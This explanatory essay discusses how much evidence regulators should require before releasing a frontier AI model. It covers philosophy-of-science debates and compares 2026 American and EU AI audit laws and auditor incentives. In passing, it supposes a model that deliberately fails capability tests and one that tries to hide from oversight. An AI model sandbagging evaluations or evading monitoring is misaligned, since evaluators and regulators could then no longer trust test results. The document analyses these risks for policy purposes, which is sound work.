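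## Who decides how much evidence is enough, and what do current laws require?

An official who has heard both specialists and still has a doubt about model M must either approve or refuse it. How much doubt the official should tolerate depends partly on what would happen if M proved dangerous. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave weighing those consequences to others. Legislators now face the same question, and most have left it to developers or auditors.

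### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses, and because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that their first bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

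M shows how this works. The thorough test left a reviewer 95% sure that M lacks the dangerous skill, so there is a 5% chance that M has it. Suppose that releasing M would be worth $100 million to the public, and that if M has the skill, somebody will use it to do harm. On average the release does more good than harm if:

chance that M has the skill × cost of the harm < benefit of the release

| Cost of the harm | Average cost at a 5% chance | Highest chance that would justify release | Decision |
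|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 10% | Release M |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.1% | Don't release M |

The test, the score and the 5% are the same in both rows, yet the developer needs better evidence for the larger harm. A second test, equally thorough and fully independent of the first, would reduce the chance that M has the skill to about 0.28%, which is still too high. A third would reduce it to about 0.015%. But a model that failed the first test on purpose could fail the other two too, so three tests may provide little more evidence than one.

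The formula also contains a value judgement, because it treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a smaller, guaranteed loss with the same expected value. Many people would refuse to risk the enormous loss for an ordinary commercial product.

### Could scientists just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single amount of evidence would suit all of them. On this view, the reviewer reports the 5% and the government works out the rest of the table.

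Rudner had expected this answer. He thought a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a second hypothesis about it. His reply seems logically right, but it doesn't explain how the scientist gets the figure.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who has defended Rudner since 2000, looked at how scientists produce such figures. In one of her examples, different groups of pathologists examined rat liver slides from the same experiment between 1978 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and they disagreed about how many rats had tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks unnecessary regulation, while calling it harmless risks people's health. Pathologists have to classify each slide before anyone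 can calculate a probability, so the official who receives the probability can't undo those choices.

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol similarly depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR published all three estimates. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended Jeffrey along these lines, arguing that scientists can avoid the value judgements by stating their uncertainty fully enough. Reporting alternative results is practical for one or two important choices. But M's testers also decided how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. Nobody could read a report with a separate result for every combination. A regulator could reasonably ask for alternative results where a choice changes the answer most, and accept that the testers' judgement affects the rest.

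Douglas also says that values can affect how much evidence people demand but can't serve as evidence. M's usefulness in medicine might persuade an official to tolerate a 5% chance that M is dangerous, but it is no reason to think the chance is lower than 5%.

### Where do engineers get their numbers?

Safety engineers use figures such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but the history of that figure suggests that they have not settled how much evidence is enough. Aviation regulators started from the record of existing airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided by a hundred to get one in a billion hours for each.

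Engineering determined how the starting figure was divided, but the figure itself was an accident rate that passengers and governments had tolerated in practice. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and a regulator could hardly wait for one to build up.

Britain's nuclear limits also have a public history. In 1987, Frank Layfield, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. The regulator published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992 after public comment. The figures nuclear inspectors use today come from that tradition.

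This part of the standard therefore can't come from engineering practice alone. Engineers can estimate what it would cost to make a risk ten times smaller, divide a limit among the parts of a system, and judge whether a safety case meets that limit, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths a year the public should accept in exchange for better software. This part also depends least on AI developers, because a parliament can set a limit without knowing how to elicit a model's capabilities.

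Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in their scheming safety case that society should decide what counts as severe harm. That is a reasonable position for a company, but a safety case still needs a figure in the meantime. DeepMind gave none, though it could have used one and labelled it provisional.

### What the new laws and agreements say

Since July 2026, American politicians have produced several texts about auditing AI companies:

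- **Illinois.** Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.
- **Congress.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would create a federal system of audits and licensed verifiers. It went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
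- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September, and an executive order about them on 18 September.
- **The White House.** President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September.

The European Union already had its AI Act and a 2025 code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the Act. The table compares what auditors are expected to do under each text.

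| Text | Who may audit | What the auditor judges | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | Whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it | The developer's |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same | Whether the developer has followed its framework | The developer's, subject to federal minimum requirements |
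| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A verifier with a federal licence | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A general test in the bill, applied with the verifier's own methods |
| California SB 813 | A verifier that the state has designated, if the company wants one | The risks of an AI system | The verifier's |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor | Controls needed to comply with state law, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards | The state's and the company's |
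| California's executive order (proposals only) | A designated verifier, perhaps based inside the company | The company's framework, transparency reports and risk assessments | Whatever the verifier considers adequate |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator that works with the company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The company's |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission and experts it appoints, plus outside evaluators that the company finds | Whether the company has assessed and reduced the most serious risks | The company's, but the company must justify it and the Commission can challenge it |

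### Checking a company against its own rules

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The legislature has therefore answered the question that DeepMind left to society, for Illinois, but it has not said how probable such an incident is allowed to be.

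From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor reports each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework. The auditor must use generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to conduct an audit but don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

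Suppose M's developer writes in its framework that a model is dangerous only if it solves 55 of the 60 proxy tasks. An outside tester has already got M to solve 38. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the tests, compared the score with the threshold and published a summary, then reports that the developer complied. A more cautious company sets its threshold at 20, then releases a model that solves 25 tasks without adding the safeguards it had promised. Its auditor has to report a violation, although its model solved fewer tasks than M. Auditing companies against their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to promise less.

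These audits can still be useful. An auditor who compared developers' promises with their practice might have caught xAI's failure to publish a model card for Grok 4, or the lapse in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Illinois also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days, so critics can examine those reasons if the developer weakens its thresholds.

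The White House accord is looser. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so if M's developer intended to monitor one conversation in a thousand and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring is operating as intended.

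National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test, or whether anyone will publish the results. It also carries no penalties. The companies' December pledges added deadlines but no outside standard.

### California leaves the standard to the verifiers

California lawmakers took a different approach and revised it more than once. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that would have given developers immunity from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. A California State Assembly analysis describes a later version, in which a state commission would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for the legal minimum and one for advanced safety.

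The law that passed contains neither the immunity nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative tracker's copy of the final text, has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they want to use. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for designation, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The criteria describe a good verifier but don't define a safe model.

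No company has to hire one of these verifiers. If someone later sues a company for harm its AI caused, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A judge would then have to decide how much weight to give the audit, and judges found similar decisions hard with flawed scientific studies.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. Under the law's original timetable, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state from the start of 2029. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, told CBS News, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, auditors must describe whether a company followed its internal safety standards, so they would judge the company partly by standards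 it wrote.

In his order, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward to 2027 and asked a group of experts to recommend stronger laws by 16 November. One proposal, according to Random Lengths News, is to have companies' frameworks and risk assessments verified under standards "deemed adequate by an independent verification organization". This would let an outsider reject a threshold of 55 out of 60, which an Illinois auditor can't do. But the outsider would be a private organisation, and two such organisations could accept very different thresholds.

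### A standard in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest outside standard of the American texts. It would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years to undergo an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

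The bill defines that phrase to mean that safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. By passing the bill, Congress would adopt a formula close to the one in the example of M.

The American test weighs a model's expected harm against its benefits, which is unusual for a safety regulator. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, for an expected cost of $10 billion. It would pass if its benefits were worth $50 billion, but an equally dangerous model with benefits worth $5 billion would fail. British nuclear inspectors, by contrast, generally treat some risks as unacceptable however useful the plant is, and expect operators to reduce smaller risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the American test, a developer with a valuable enough model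 could leave out cheap safeguards and still pass.

A verifier would also need to estimate the benefits, and knowing how to test models for dangerous abilities is little help with that. The benefits and risks may fall on different people, and someone has to decide whether profits count and what value to put on faster medical research and on lives lost in an attack.

The verifier would make most of these choices, with some public control. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its methods and metrics, and the official could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The official could ask expert panels for advice. If the official reviewed the plans seriously, the bill would allow for a public decision about acceptable risk, even though Congress had not made one itself.

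The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had ignored it. This rule would give verifiers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to list every conceivable fault, in which case officials would learn little from them.

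The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on audits and verification of catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would require a judgement about whether safeguards are adequate for only the largest companies, and states could not extend that requirement to smaller ones.

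### The European version

Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted, is a straightforward way for a company to show that it complies.

A company that signs the code writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and must justify them. It must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one it has already shown to be acceptable, or it can't find anyone qualified. It also sends the Commission a report on the model, similar to a safety case, that explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable.

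Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, restrict the model's sale, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So a public authority in Europe can tell M's developer that a threshold of 55 out of 60 is too high, and has some means of making it comply. But neither the Act nor the code states an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so the Commission would have to defend its own view of what is acceptable.

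### Can verification be kept apart from politics?

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. He wants the government to set standards for outcomes and licensed verifiers to determine whether AI systems meet them. He thinks this division would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

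Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, disagrees in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Scholl points out that vaccines have been politicized even though they are safe, and sees nothing in Freedman's proposal that would protect AI testing better.

Freedman can fairly reply that people argue over vaccines despite good evidence, and that they would be worse off without that evidence. Much of a verifier's work is establishing facts that don't depend on anyone's politics or on how much risk a government accepts, such as the fact that M solved 6 tasks under one set of conditions and 38 under another.

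Freedman faces a harder problem, which Douglas raised against Jeffrey's similar division of labour. A verifier has to decide how hard to try to elicit M's abilities, and when a doubt is small enough to leave out of the summary. Those decisions depend partly on how bad a mistake would be. If the government has said how much risk it will accept, the verifier can at least make them with that limit in mind and explain them to officials. Verifiers have no such limit under SB 813 as passed, because California adopted Freedman's verifiers without the outcome standards they were supposed to work to.

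### Will paid auditors go easy on their clients?

Scholl objects mainly to the verifiers' financial incentives, and expects them to offer clients speed and low cost while doing the minimum that the government requires. Before the financial crash of 2008, banks packaged loans together and paid credit rating agencies to rate them. If someone at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify AI verifiers, but the ratings were still too high.

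The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to stop a verifier from going easy on a client. Suppose a strict verifier would lose a client worth $20 million a year. Going easy would keep the fee but add a 1 in 500 chance each year of a scandal that destroys the firm, which is worth $1 billion. That is an average loss of $2 million a year, a tenth of the fee. Even if the scandal involved a catastrophe that cost the public $100 billion, the verifier could lose only what it was worth. Scholl gives a real example of a much smaller penalty, a $745,000 fine for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

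Customers often discourage companies from choosing lenient verifiers, since people who buy a building don't want it to burn down. But Scholl thinks some AI buyers would prefer a lenient verifier, because a company that spends less on compliance can spend more on features. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who aren't the company's customers.

One remedy is to assign verifiers at random, so that a company can't choose its own. Scholl mentions this but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

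An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the loss need not be so serious. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. Their reports became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution.

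The experiment showed that auditors can have a reason to do better without competing for clients, but it changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. A similar arrangement might work for harmless proxy tasks, because a second team can repeat them. It would work less well for judgements that nobody can check, such as whether a company's oversight would catch a model that was trying to hide.

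### Who pays, and who chooses?

Anthropic has already had to make these choices. It has promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company with about as much access as its own employees. The first evaluator it chose was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

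A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. This seems sensible, because such business can make an evaluator reluctant to criticize. If Accenture wrote a harsh report on Anthropic, it could damage its partnership with Anthropic, which may be worth far more than the evaluation fee. Accenture is large enough to survive without the fee itself, which might make it more willing to risk losing that fee than a small firm with one client would be.

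Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for such evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work. These evaluators would take no fee from Anthropic but would still depend on it for access.

It is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic under the new laws. The Illinois law bars either side from having "a financial interest in the other", and their joint business group might count as one. California's AB 1405 has a broader test, which Accenture would probably find harder to meet. It bars an auditor from taking on a company if a business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's objectivity (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act goes further and would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry.

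The Illinois law and SB 813 both let a company pay its reviewer as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes its report can still hire someone else the next year, so a reviewer who wants to keep the work has a reason to write a favorable one.

Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred them from working for a company for a year after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. A stricter rule would have a drawback, because few people understand frontier models and many of them move between laboratories and evaluators, but a one-year ban is not very long.

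Britain's nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's costs, and this causes less trouble than the rating agencies did because an operator who dislikes an inspector's decision can't switch to another regulator. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers a fee and choose the reviewers itself. None of the American texts provides for this. Even under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire a licensed verifier of its own choice.
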